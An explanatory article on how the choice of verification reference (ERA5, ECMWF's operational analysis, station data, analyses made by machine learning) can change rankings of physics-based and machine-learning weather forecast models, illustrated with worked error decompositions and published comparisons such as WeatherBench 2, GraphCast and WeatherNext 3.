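# How the choice of verification reference changes rankings of weather models

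## What a weather forecast is scored against, and how that can change a ranking

Forecast verification measures how good weather forecasts are. An evaluator compares a set of past forecasts with a record of the weather that followed and condenses the differences into a score. Weather centres rely on such scores when they decide whether a new version of a model should replace the old one. Since about 2022, research groups have also used them to compare physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere step by step through time, with machine-learning models, which learn from past data how the weather develops.

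A forecast is scored against a verification reference, a dataset that stands in for what happened. Machine-learning papers usually call it "ground truth", which is a little misleading because every reference is an estimate with its own errors. References also disagree with one another, sometimes enough to cause a ranking reversal, in which one model beats another against one reference but loses to it against a second, even though the forecasts are the same. Understanding these reversals requires some background on how forecasts and references are made, because the two share many of the same tools.

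### Two ways of making a forecast

Physics-based forecasting has four stages: observations, data assimilation, the forecast model and post-processing (Pinnington, 2026, *Introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)*). Pinnington works at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts are the usual benchmark for others. In data assimilation, ECMWF merges recent observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. This estimate is called the analysis. Starting from it, ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), computes the state of the atmosphere a short time later, and repeats this step until the forecast reaches 10 to 15 days ahead.

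The IFS works on a grid with a spacing of about 9 km. Many cloud processes are smaller than that, so its designers approximate their effect with simplified formulas. ECMWF runs the model once as a high-resolution forecast (HRES) and also as an ensemble (ENS), which consists of a control run and 50 runs with slightly altered starting states and physics. The spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global weather models, reports that one 15-day run at 9 km takes about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes of 128 cores each.

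A machine-learning model uses a neural network instead of the equations. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023) describes how these models are usually built. Developers use ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, typically with 1979 to 2017 for training and development and 2018 held back for testing. The network takes variables such as temperature and wind at one time and predicts the same variables one step later, most often six hours. Developers train it to minimize the mean squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. To produce a forecast, the network starts from an analysis, predicts six hours ahead, and then repeats the process from its own prediction. A 14-day forecast takes 56 steps.

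Machine-learning weather models take much more computing to train than to run. Google DeepMind's GraphCast took four weeks to train on 32 specialised chips, but it produces a forecast in about a minute on one. ECMWF has run its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025. Some developers also fine-tune a model by training it further on the analyses that a weather centre produces day by day. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS version 1.1 on seven years of these analyses, from January 2016 to January 2023, according to *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026).

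Analyses can enter a comparison in three places. Nearly every model starts its forecast from one, most machine-learning models learn from a long series of them, and the evaluator often scores all the models against one. A few newer systems, including the one Pinnington presents, learn to forecast directly from observations.

### Analyses, reanalyses and station readings

ECMWF's *Fact sheet* (2020) defines an analysis as a "physically consistent blend of observations with a short-range forecast" that itself started from the previous analysis. Suppose the short-range forecast gives 10 °C for a grid cell and a thermometer there reads 12 °C. If the system's designers assume that both are equally accurate, the analysis is 11 °C. If the cell were far from any observation, the analysis would stay at or near 10 °C. For the IFS, ECMWF repeats this process every six hours, using observations made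 within three hours of the analysis time.

A reanalysis is a long series of such analyses for past dates, all made with one fixed system, whereas the system behind a centre's everyday analyses changes whenever the centre upgrades its model. ERA5 is a reanalysis that ECMWF built with the version of the IFS that was operational in 2016. It has hourly data from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km. A reanalysis can also use later observations, because it doesn't have to be ready in time to start a forecast. ERA5's estimate for midnight UTC uses observations from up to nine hours afterwards.

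A system's own analysis is the analysis that the system produced or that its forecast started from. HRES-fc0 is the zero-hour field, or initial state, of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Researchers often use it as a convenient form of ECMWF's operational analysis.

A weather station measures conditions such as temperature, rainfall and wind at one place. The main advantage of using its readings as a reference is that no weather model shaped them. However, Rasp and colleagues note that stations cover the globe very unevenly, vary in quality, and may not represent the grid cell they are compared with. Meteorologists call this last problem representativeness error. Janjić and colleagues describe it as the gap between a value at a single point in space and time and a model value that stands for an average over both. For example, a hilltop station may correctly read 14 °C while the average over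 its 31 km grid cell is 18 °C. A perfect forecast of that average would then appear to be 4 °C wrong.

None of these estimates is the true state of the atmosphere, which remains unknown (Feng et al., 2020). Hamill (2013), in *Estimating analysis error statistics using the TIGGE database*, compared a year of global analyses from five forecasting centres and found very large differences for many common variables, some random and some systematic. The centres were describing the same atmosphere on the same days, so at least four of the five analyses must have been appreciably wrong wherever they differed that much.

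The quality of a reference also depends on the variable. According to Rasp and colleagues, reanalyses represent large-scale pressure patterns and upper-air temperature and wind well. They are less reliable near the ground, where observations are sparser and small-scale physics matters more. Rain is the least reliable, because ERA5 does not directly take in rainfall measurements such as radar, and its rain often differs considerably from gauge and radar measurements.

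### The scores

Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts at midnight on Monday and describes midnight on Thursday has a lead time of three days. Evaluators score each lead time separately because errors grow with lead time.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the standard score for a single-valued forecast. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. Four temperature forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 3 and 5 °C have squared errors of 1, 1, 9 and 25, which average 9, so the RMSE is 3 °C. This is higher than the average miss of 2.5 °C because squaring gives large errors more weight. Global scores also weight each grid cell by its area so that the many tiny cells near the poles don't dominate. The algebra below uses mean squared error, which ranks models in the same order as RMSE because taking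 the square root doesn't change the order.

The Brier score applies to probability forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If "rain" means at least 1 mm, and a gauge recorded 1.2 mm where a reanalysis has 0.8 mm, the same forecast scores 0.09 against the gauge and 0.49 against the reanalysis.

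The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole range of possible values. In the form that Rasp and colleagues use, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the value in the reference, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E denotes the average over such draws. Take a forecast that gives equal probability to 10 °C and 14 °C when the reference says 12 °C. Every draw misses by 2, so the first term is 2. Two draws differ by 4 half the time and by 0 otherwise, which makes the second term ½ × 2 = 1. The CRPS is therefore 1 °C. A forecaster who had simply said 10 °C would get 2 °C, since for a single value the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. There is another way to read the score. For any threshold, say 13 °C, the forecast implies a probability of staying below it, and one can compute a Brier score for that event. Adding up the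 Brier scores over all possible thresholds gives the CRPS.

Both the Brier score and the CRPS are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. If the real chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. Some plausible-looking scores are not proper. If the evaluator used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42, while one who exaggerated to 100% would expect a better score of 0.30.

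A proper score does not correct for a bad reference, though. The expected CRPS is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the distribution of y, the reference value. If the reference is systematically 1 °C too warm, the forecast with the best expected CRPS is also 1 °C too warm.

### What a score against a reference contains

Call the forecast f, the reference r and the unknown truth t. The forecast error is e = f − t, and the reference error is u = r − t. An evaluator can observe neither of them, only the difference f − r, which equals e − u. Squaring that and averaging over many cases gives

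mean of (f − r)² = mean of e² + mean of u² − 2 × mean of (e × u)

When both errors average out to zero, the first two terms are the error variances of the forecast and of the reference, and the last contains their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time:

error against the reference = error against the truth + error variance of the reference − 2 × covariance of the two errors

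*Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo, 2015) and *"Twin-analysis" verification* (Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues, 2020) both use this identity. The error variance of the reference is the same for every model scored against it, so it makes them all look worse by the same amount and cannot change their order. The covariance can differ from model to model, so it can change the order.

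Suppose the reference has an error variance of 1.0. Model A has an error variance of 2.0, and its errors are uncorrelated with the reference's. Model B is less accurate, with an error variance of 2.4, but its errors have a covariance of 0.6 with the reference's.

| | Error against the truth | Reference error variance | 2 × covariance | Error against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
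| Model B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

A has a lower error than B when both are scored against the truth (2.0 to 2.4), but B has the lower error when they are scored against the reference (2.2 to 3.0). B's lead of 0.8 against the reference is twice A's true lead of 0.4. A covariance of 0.2 between B's errors and the reference's, which is a correlation of only about 0.13, would be enough to tie the two models at 3.0.

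With no covariance, the scores would be 3.0 and 3.4. A would still lead, but B's error would be only 13% larger than A's against the noisy reference, compared with 20% against the truth. An independent but inaccurate reference therefore keeps the expected order but makes it harder to detect, so the evaluator needs more cases to be sure of it.

A constant offset can have the same effect as a covariance. Suppose the reference is 1 °C too warm everywhere and otherwise perfect. Models A and B both have an error variance of 2.0, but A has no offset and B also runs 1 °C too warm. Against the truth, A's mean squared error is 2.0 and B's is 2.0 + 1² = 3.0. Against the reference, A appears 1 °C too cold and B appears to have no offset, so A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0. The general identity covers this case too, because the mean of e × u is 0 for A and 1 for B, even though the covariance is 0 for both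 because the reference error is constant.

### Where shared errors come from

*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) describes the ideal reference as one whose errors are unbiased and independent of the forecast's errors. A system's own analysis does not meet this ideal, because it is made partly from a forecast by the same system.

Blending a forecast into the analysis lowers the forecast's measured error against that analysis. If a short-range forecast and an observation have independent errors, each with a variance of 1.0, and the analysis is the average of the two, then the analysis error has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the forecast error. Measured against this analysis, the forecast has an error variance of 1.0 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is half its true value. An equally good forecast from an unrelated system would score 1.0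 + 0.5 = 1.5. Hotta and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where a centre assimilated no observations, the analysis would be the forecast itself and the RMSE would be 0.

Bowler and colleagues, at the UK's Met Office, tested how this affects decisions. They used a toy atmosphere with a single chaotic variable, so the true state was known. Their assimilation system had one adjustable setting, the assumed size of the short-range forecast's error, which determines how much weight the observations get. After 200,000 cycles of analysis and forecast, the setting that gave the smallest forecast error against the truth was about 0.036. Judged against the system's own analyses, the best setting appeared to be about 0.026. Tuning the system by its own-analysis score would therefore have given the observations too little weight and made the forecasts worse. Bowler and colleagues report similar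 results for two other simple chaotic models, although all of these models are far simpler than a real forecasting system.

Hotta and colleagues measured the effect in the operational system of the Japan Meteorological Agency. They ran two copies of the assimilation cycle with the same model and observations but independent starting points. They then scored the first copy's forecasts against its own analyses and against those of the second copy. The forecasts were the same both times, so any difference in score came from the verification method. Overall, the own-analysis scores were significantly better up to a lead time of about two days. The advantage lasted only about a day for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow at about 5.5 km altitude. It lasted beyond three days for temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. At 24 hours, the spurious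 gain in 500 hPa height was about as large as the difference made by adding or removing one type of satellite instrument, the sort of change that centres run such tests to judge.

The twin method probably understates the problem. Both copies use the same model, so they share its biases, which cancel out in the comparison. Hotta and colleagues acknowledge this and call the bias part very difficult to tackle.

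Machine-learning models can acquire shared errors in another way. A network trained on ERA5 will tend to reproduce whatever is predictable in ERA5, including predictable mistakes such as a steady warm bias over some region. One would expect the resulting advantage to last longer than the one in the Japanese experiment, since it does not depend on a recent common ancestor, but its size has to be measured for each model and variable.

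### Three faults in a comparison

Reversals arise from three different faults in the design of a comparison. They are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies.

A ranking can change when the evaluator scores each model against a different dataset, because the references' errors can then add different amounts to the models' scores. For example, two equally good models whose errors are independent of the reference's and have a variance of 2.0 would score 2.4 and 3.0 if their references had error variances of 0.4 and 1.0. This matters in practice because evaluators usually score machine-learning models against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's own analysis.

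The choice of reference can also affect comparisons between versions of a single model. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS to Cycle 50r1, which changed the operational analysis, and released version 2 of the AIFS alongside it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) first scored each AIFS version against the analysis it started from, the old one for version 1.1 and the new one for version 2. Version 2 did better on most measures over the first five days, but its 2-metre temperature errors in the Arctic were up to 30% larger. When both versions were started from the new analysis and scored against it, version 2 compared much more favourably, and the losses in near-surface temperature were also less evident against observations. The second comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference, because version 1.1 had to start from an analysis it was not trained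 on, but it does show that the 30% figure reflects changes in both the model and the reference.

A second fault is scoring all models against a dataset that some of them were trained on. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that ERA5 can favour the models trained on it and that the operational analysis may favour HRES. Using the same reference for every model is therefore not enough to make a comparison neutral.

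The same ECMWF upgrade showed how closely a model can fit one particular analysis. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran several models for two months from both the old and the new analysis, and scored each upper-air forecast against the analysis it started from. With the new analysis, the IFS improved, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, two machine-learning models without fine-tuning, hardly changed. GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1, which had all been fine-tuned, got worse, even though ECMWF (2026) regards the new analysis as more accurate. Results near the ground, scored against station reports, were broadly similar but more varied, so at least part of the decline was real and not an artefact of the scoring. The fine-tuned models had presumably learned some peculiarities of the old analysis.

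No dataset is an obvious choice for everyone. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) observe that developers both train and evaluate models mainly on ERA5. They would like more variety, but warn that evaluating models on different datasets may make comparisons unfair, while a single standard dataset encourages developers to overfit to it.

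The remaining fault is a shared reference that is inaccurate for the variable or region in question, whether or not any model trained on it. By the decomposition above, inaccuracy alone only makes a ranking less clear. A reversal requires that some model share the inaccuracy, which can easily happen. A reanalysis on a coarse grid and a model that produces overly smooth fields both flatten the core of a tropical cyclone, so the model can look accurate because it has the same error as the reference. Messori and colleagues report that conclusions about cyclone intensity can reverse between ERA5 and best-track data, which are estimates of each storm's position and strength that specialists compile after the event. Regions with few observations carry a similar risk. NCEP, the modelling arm of the US weather service, warned in 2010 that forecast errors come out too small there when the reference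 is an analysis, because the analysis is based mostly on the forecast.

A single comparison can have more than one of these problems. ERA5's rainfall is unreliable, and a network that learned rain from ERA5 may have learned the same errors, so scoring its rainfall against ERA5 uses a reference that is both inaccurate and part of the network's training data. If a dataset that blends in rain gauges replaces ERA5, the reference is no longer the training data, but it may still be inaccurate, since rainfall datasets also differ from one another.

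## ERA5 for some models, ECMWF's own analysis for others

Researchers usually score machine-learning models against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's own analysis. This extends a rule that weather centres had long used among themselves, where it had already caused problems.

### How weather centres compare themselves

The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System* (WMO-No. 485) sets out a standard procedure for scoring global forecasts so that centres can exchange results. Centres put their fields on a common grid with a spacing of 1.5°, about 170 km at the equator, and each centre scores its forecasts against its own analysis.

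Scoring each centre's forecasts against its own analysis avoids a dispute over whose analysis is best. But Hotta and colleagues found in Japan that forecasts scored too well in the first days when verified against an analysis from their own system. This advantage grows with the weight that an analysis gives to the short-range forecast, so the practice can change the ranking by favouring centres that give observations less weight.

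TIGGE, the THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble, is an archive of ensemble forecasts collected from weather centres around the world since October 2006. It made it possible to see how much the choice of analysis matters. Park, Buizza and Leutbecher (2008) compared eight of these ensembles over four periods between December 2006 and November 2007, although some periods had data from only three to five centres. They scored each ensemble against its own analysis, the zero-hour field of its control run. For Northern Hemisphere 500 hPa height, ECMWF's control run had the lowest error for the first eight days, an advantage equivalent to 6 to 12 hours of lead time.

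For temperature at 850 hPa in the tropics, the UK Met Office's ensemble came out best in three of the four periods, and ECMWF's did worse than many others. A good part of that result came from the scoring. Park and colleagues used a skill score, which compares an ensemble with a simple baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (score of the ensemble) / (score of the baseline)

Their baseline was the normal range of temperatures for the place and season, which they took from ERA-40, an older ECMWF reanalysis. The Met Office's analyses differed systematically from ECMWF's, so a baseline built from ECMWF data was a poor forecast of the Met Office's analysis. This raised the baseline's score, which is the denominator in the skill calculation, and so raised the Met Office's skill. Suppose two ensembles both score 0.10, where lower is better. If the baseline scores 0.14 against ECMWF's analysis and 0.20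 against the Met Office's, ECMWF's ensemble gets a skill of 0.29 and the Met Office's gets 0.50. In the real data, the two ensembles' scores were much closer together than their skill.

Park and colleagues then corrected the bias of each ensemble and scored them all against a single analysis, ECMWF's own. This time ECMWF's ensemble beat the Met Office's in the tropics, an early example of a ranking reversal. The bias correction and the reference changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Bias correction removes steady offsets between a forecast and a reference, but it leaves the random errors that ECMWF's forecasts share with its analysis, and these would still have helped ECMWF at short lead times.

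Park and colleagues called the choice of a verifying analysis a non-trivial problem, since few of the available analyses were equally good and each might be the best in a different region. A later TIGGE comparison, for the winter of 2008/09, used ERA-Interim, the ECMWF reanalysis that preceded ERA5. In a lecture, Leutbecher (2010) described ERA-Interim as a "quasi-independent analysis". It was not fully independent because ECMWF made it with a version of the IFS, so ECMWF's ensemble probably shared more errors with it than the other ensembles did.

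### The same rule with a reanalysis on one side

Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and started its forecasts from it, whereas HRES started from ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES would therefore have had an error against ERA5 even at hour zero. To avoid this, *GraphCast* (2022) scores GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, which consists of the opening fields of HRES forecasts. For example, it compares a 12-hour HRES forecast that started at 06 UTC with the opening field of the HRES forecast that started at 18 UTC.

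WeatherBench 2 adopted the same convention in 2023 for the same reason. Rasp and colleagues argue that scoring the IFS against ERA5 would unfairly disadvantage it against models both trained and tested on ERA5. The benchmark makes an exception for rain, scoring every model, including the IFS, against ERA5 because the operational analysis contains no rainfall totals. Google Research's *FAQ* on the benchmark's website still describes the convention as typical and distinguishes scores "vs Analysis" from scores "vs ERA5".

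The case for the convention is that it treats every model's starting point as correct, so it penalizes a model only for errors that arise during the forecast, not for differences between two analyses. Ramavajjala and Mitra support this argument for the IFS. They point out that nobody tuned the IFS to predict ERA5, while developers of machine-learning models tuned theirs to do so, and that the IFS's score against ERA5 may therefore not mean much.

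However, they do not regard the convention as a safe guide to performance, because a model that ranks first in this setting may not do so in daily operation, where it must start from a different field and predict a different one. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, also question whether scores against two different references can be compared directly.

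The two references may well differ in how hard they are to predict. WeatherBench 2 shows that HRES fields, which come from a finer grid, generally have more small-scale variation than ERA5. Small features are easy to misplace, so a reference that contains more of them tends to produce larger errors. GraphCast's comparison retains some of this difference because it uses a 0.25° grid (about 28 km), while WeatherBench 2 removes most of it by averaging everything to the WMO's 1.5° grid. HRES-fc0 can also change during a test, because ECMWF switched to a new version of the IFS in June 2018, the year of GraphCast's main evaluation.

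### What the IFS loses when ERA5 is the reference

Rasp and colleagues scored the IFS for 2020 against both ERA5 and ECMWF's own analysis. It did worse against ERA5, most clearly at early lead times. The gap narrowed at longer lead times but persisted for some variables, such as 2-metre temperature. They attribute this remaining gap to a probable bias between the two analyses.

HRES scores better against its own analysis than against ERA5 partly because it shares random errors with its own analysis but not with ERA5. This part of the gap disappears as the influence of the initial conditions fades. A steady offset between the analyses persists because the IFS tends to drift towards the same offset as its own analysis. The offset adds the same amount to the mean squared error against ERA5 at every lead time, so its effect on RMSE is smaller when the forecast error is larger. An offset of 0.5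 °C adds 0.25 °C², which raises an RMSE of 0.8 °C on day one to 0.94 °C (18%), but an RMSE of 2.5 °C on day ten to only 2.55 °C (2%).

This kind of penalty changes a ranking only if it is larger than the gap between the models. Gneiting and colleagues tested this with the WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020, at lead times of one, three, five, seven and ten days. They used a variant of the CRPS that first recalibrates each model's output to the reference at every grid point, so a constant offset does not affect a model's score. In one comparison, HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all started from the IFS analysis and were scored against it. In the other, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 and HRES from the IFS analysis, and all three were scored once against ERA5 and once against the IFS analysis.

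| Variable | Order when all start from the IFS analysis, scored on it | Order when the machine-learning models start from ERA5, scored on each reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, HRES | Generally the same order on both |
| Wind speed at 10 m | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, HRES | Generally the same order on both |
| Temperature at 2 m | GraphCast, HRES, Pangu-Weather | Position of HRES depends on the reference and lead time |

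For pressure and wind, the ranking did not depend on the reference. For 2-metre temperature it did, even though the recalibration had removed any constant offset. The cause must be something that varies, perhaps an offset that changes with the time of day or the season. Gneiting and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance at each of 29,040 grid points. For temperature, a great many of them were not significant, so the choice of reference mostly changed the order of models that were nearly tied.

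They also checked how unequal the two targets are by comparing each machine-learning model's skill when started from and scored against ERA5 with its skill when started from and scored against the IFS analysis. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, the two scores differed by at most 0.018 in 29 of 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time. The exception was Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecasts, which scored 0.865 against ERA5 and 0.843 against the IFS analysis.

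Gneiting and colleagues take this as a sign that both references are sound. That seems right for most purposes, but when skill is high, a small difference in skill can mean a larger relative difference in error. Pangu-Weather's error in that case was 0.135 of the baseline's on ERA5 and 0.157 on the IFS analysis, or 16% more. Some of the increase may be because the IFS analysis is harder to predict, and some because Pangu-Weather, trained only on ERA5, started from an unfamiliar field.

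A physics-based model can also be started from ERA5 and scored against it, as the machine-learning models are. ECMWF ran 10-day forecasts from ERA5 with the version of the IFS that produced ERA5, and WeatherBench 2 includes them as a like-for-like baseline. But this version, the 2016 IFS on a 31 km grid, is older and coarser than the operational one, so a machine-learning model that beats it may not beat the forecast people would otherwise use.

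### Observations from after the start time

Regardless of which reference is more accurate, ERA5 has another advantage as a starting field because its estimates can use observations made after the time they describe. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. Its estimate for midnight can therefore use observations from the following nine hours, while its estimate for 06 UTC can use only those from the following three.

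| Time of the analysis (UTC) | Latest observations in ERA5 | Latest observations in the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9 hours later | 3 hours later |
| 06 | 3 hours later | 3 hours later |
| 12 | 9 hours later | 3 hours later |
| 18 | 3 hours later | 3 hours later |

A model that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore has some information about the following morning's weather. Researchers call this look-ahead. Google DeepMind measured its effect by starting GraphCast at different times of day. Forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC were better than those from 06 and 18 UTC, and the benefit lasted from short to long lead times. Rasp and colleagues put the benefit at up to 5% of the RMSE. Google DeepMind found the same pattern with its ensemble model GenCast, whose CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE were consistently better with the longer look-ahead (*GenCast*, 2023).

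Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *WeatherNext 3* that a roughly 5% improvement in upper-air scores is equivalent to about 6 hours of lead time, meaning that a forecast is as good as an older model's forecast for a time 6 hours nearer. Six hours is also the difference between the two look-aheads. Since 5% is the largest effect that GraphCast showed, about three to six hours seems a reasonable range for the effect of start time. The estimate comes from comparing WeatherNext 3, which Google introduced in September 2026, with its predecessor WeatherNext 2, so the choice of start time alone can affect scores about as much as a generation of model development.

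Look-ahead also affects the reference. Suppose GraphCast and HRES both start at 06 UTC and forecast 12 UTC. GraphCast is scored against an ERA5 field that contains observations from up to nine hours after 12 UTC, while HRES is scored against an analysis that contains observations from only up to three hours after. GraphCast's task may be harder, because its target contains more information that was not available at the start. Google DeepMind dealt with both problems by starting its forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC and scoring them only at lead times that are multiples of 12 hours, so that every start and every target had a look-ahead of three hours.

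This solution works only at shorter lead times, because ECMWF's HRES runs from 06 and 18 UTC extended only 3.75 days. Google DeepMind compared GraphCast and HRES forecasts from the same start times up to 3.5 days. Beyond that, it compared GraphCast from 06 and 18 UTC with HRES from 00 and 12 UTC. HRES runs from 00 and 12 UTC tend to have slightly lower errors, by less than 2% at the longer lead times, so the mismatch favours HRES and cannot explain GraphCast's wins. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) instead extends each short HRES run with a run started six hours earlier. The forecasts are still for the same dates, but the HRES forecast is older, which may put HRES at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge.

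WeatherBench 2 accepts the look-ahead instead. It starts its forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC because ECMWF's ensemble and the IFS forecasts from ERA5 were available only for those times, and most earlier machine-learning papers had used the same times. Starting at 06 and 18 UTC would not have been entirely neutral either, since the operational analyses for those times go through fewer assimilation cycles.

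In the main WeatherBench 2 results, machine-learning models that start from ERA5 have six more hours of observations than the IFS. The benchmark also includes versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis, and they score very similarly to the ERA5 versions. This suggests that the extra observations didn't create the machine-learning models' lead, although they may have added a few percent to it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the operational versions were also verified against a different reference.

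Some results from Gneiting and colleagues separate the two effects a little better. When they used ERA5 as the reference, the machine-learning models did better if they also started from ERA5, with the largest gain in GraphCast's next-day temperature forecasts. This is to be expected, since ERA5 then supplied both the extra observations and a matching start. When they used the IFS analysis as the reference, neither start was consistently better. The advantage of matching the reference by starting from the IFS analysis seems to have roughly cancelled out the advantage of ERA5's longer look-ahead.

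The 12-hour windows also affect the scores. In WeatherBench 2, the machine-learning models' scores zigzag every six hours when plotted relative to HRES. The hours from 00 to 06 UTC lie within a single ERA5 window, where ERA5 follows the behaviour of the IFS version that produced it, so the network only has to imitate that model. A new window begins between 06 and 12 UTC, so the network must also predict how new observations will shift the estimate, which is harder. GraphCast's published results do not show the zigzag because they include only every second step.

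A similar effect occurs with operational data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 against short HRES forecasts for the hours between ECMWF analyses. The errors jump every six hours, when the reference switches from a forecast to a new analysis.

### One analysis, two versions

Besides HRES-fc0, ECMWF has HRES-an, the official analysis in its archive. HRES-an includes an extra assimilation step for surface conditions, which mainly changes surface temperature. Google DeepMind chose HRES-fc0 for GraphCast's comparison because HRES does not start from HRES-an, so scoring against HRES-an would again have given HRES an error at hour zero. WeatherBench 2 and WeatherNext 3 also use HRES-fc0, but ECMWF normally scores its forecasts against HRES-an.

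Two institutions can thus score the same 2-metre temperature forecast against "ECMWF's analysis" and get different results. Rasp and colleagues expect the difference to be small after the first few time steps, but it helps to know which version the evaluator used when comparing one-day temperature forecasts. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also scoring temperature against weather stations.

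### WeatherNext 3 against AIFS ENS

Regridding an analysis can also matter, as a recent comparison shows. Google tested WeatherNext 3 against version 2 of AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's machine-learning model, from July 1 to August 11, 2026. Both models used the operational data available at the time and had been trained partly on data from the new IFS version that ECMWF introduced that May. For the upper air, the evaluators scored each model against its own starting field, which was HRES-fc0 for WeatherNext 3 and the control run's zero-hour field for AIFS ENS.

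HRES-fc0 and the starting field of AIFS ENS come from the same raw ECMWF analysis. For HRES-fc0, Google converted ECMWF's 9 km data directly to a 0.25° grid. For AIFS ENS, ECMWF first converted the data to the coarser grid on which AIFS runs, and the 0.25° version came from that. The extra step smooths the field, so the starting field of AIFS ENS lacks some of the detail in HRES-fc0. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues report that this difference in regridding affects the scores "meaningfully".

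The size of the effect is visible in the surface variables, for which the evaluators scored WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS against HRES-fc0 on a 0.1° grid, after interpolating the AIFS ENS forecasts from 0.25°. WeatherNext 3 had a substantial advantage. To test how much of it came from the finer grid, they rescored the forecasts using only the points 0.5° apart that the two grids share, which made little difference for AIFS ENS. But when they scored AIFS ENS against its own control field at 0.25°, its CRPS fell substantially. Resolution alone therefore did not explain the penalty. The rest probably came from the different regridding, which left the AIFS ENS starting field slightly different from the reference even at the shared points.

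Even after allowing for these differences, WeatherNext 3 was better for most surface variables and lead times. The choice of reference changed the margin considerably but left most of the ranking unchanged. In the upper air, WeatherNext 3 led on every variable, by about 10% on average in the first week. For these variables, each model was scored against the reference most favourable to it, and the smoother field used for AIFS ENS was, if anything, easier to match. The regridding is therefore unlikely to have produced WeatherNext 3's lead, although it affects the 10% figure. The test also lasted only six weeks, and Rasp, Babenko and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

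The copy of a forecast that an evaluator downloads can also change its score. In a separate test for 2024, the same team obtained some of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from the TIGGE archive, which stores them at reduced resolution, and others from ECMWF's main archive. The reference came from the main archive. Errors in the TIGGE copies were about 0.02 °C larger, measured by the CRPS of 2-metre temperature. WeatherNext 3's lead was too large for this to affect its comparison with ECMWF's forecasts, but a difference of that size could reorder two nearly tied models.

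## Forecasts scored against an analysis made by machine learning

ERA5, HRES-fc0 and the other gridded references discussed so far all come from physics-based systems. Several research groups have trained neural networks to produce the analysis as well as the forecast, so the whole chain from observations to forecast runs without a physics-based model. Some of these groups follow the weather centres' rule and score each system against its own analysis. The reference for their own system is therefore the output of a network, which tends to be smoother than a physics-based analysis and so easier to predict.

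### How a network turns observations into an analysis

*HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Nvidia built with the US weather agency NOAA and the research organisation MITRE. For each analysis, the network takes in about 10 million measurements from weather balloons, aircraft, buoys, ground stations and satellites, made in a 24-hour window that ends three hours after the analysis time. Many come from microwave sounders, satellite instruments that measure radiation whose strength depends on temperature and humidity at different heights.

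HealDA first uses a small network to convert each measurement, along with its position, time and details such as the instrument's viewing angle, into a list of 32 numbers. It averages these lists within each cell of a global grid, whose 49,152 cells are about 100 km across, and merges the results from all instruments into one map. A much larger network then combines information from the whole map, so a cell with no measurements of its own can still get an estimate from distant measurements. It outputs temperature, humidity, wind and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus surface conditions. The developers trained both networks to match ERA5 for 2000 to 2021 and kept 2022 for testing.

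HealDA produces an analysis in under a second on one chip, whereas ECMWF needs about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes to make the set of analyses behind its ensemble. Unlike physics-based assimilation, HealDA doesn't blend in a short-range forecast, so its analysis can't pick up a forecast's errors that way. But errors that the network repeats from day to day can still appear in both a forecast's starting field and the reference used to score it.

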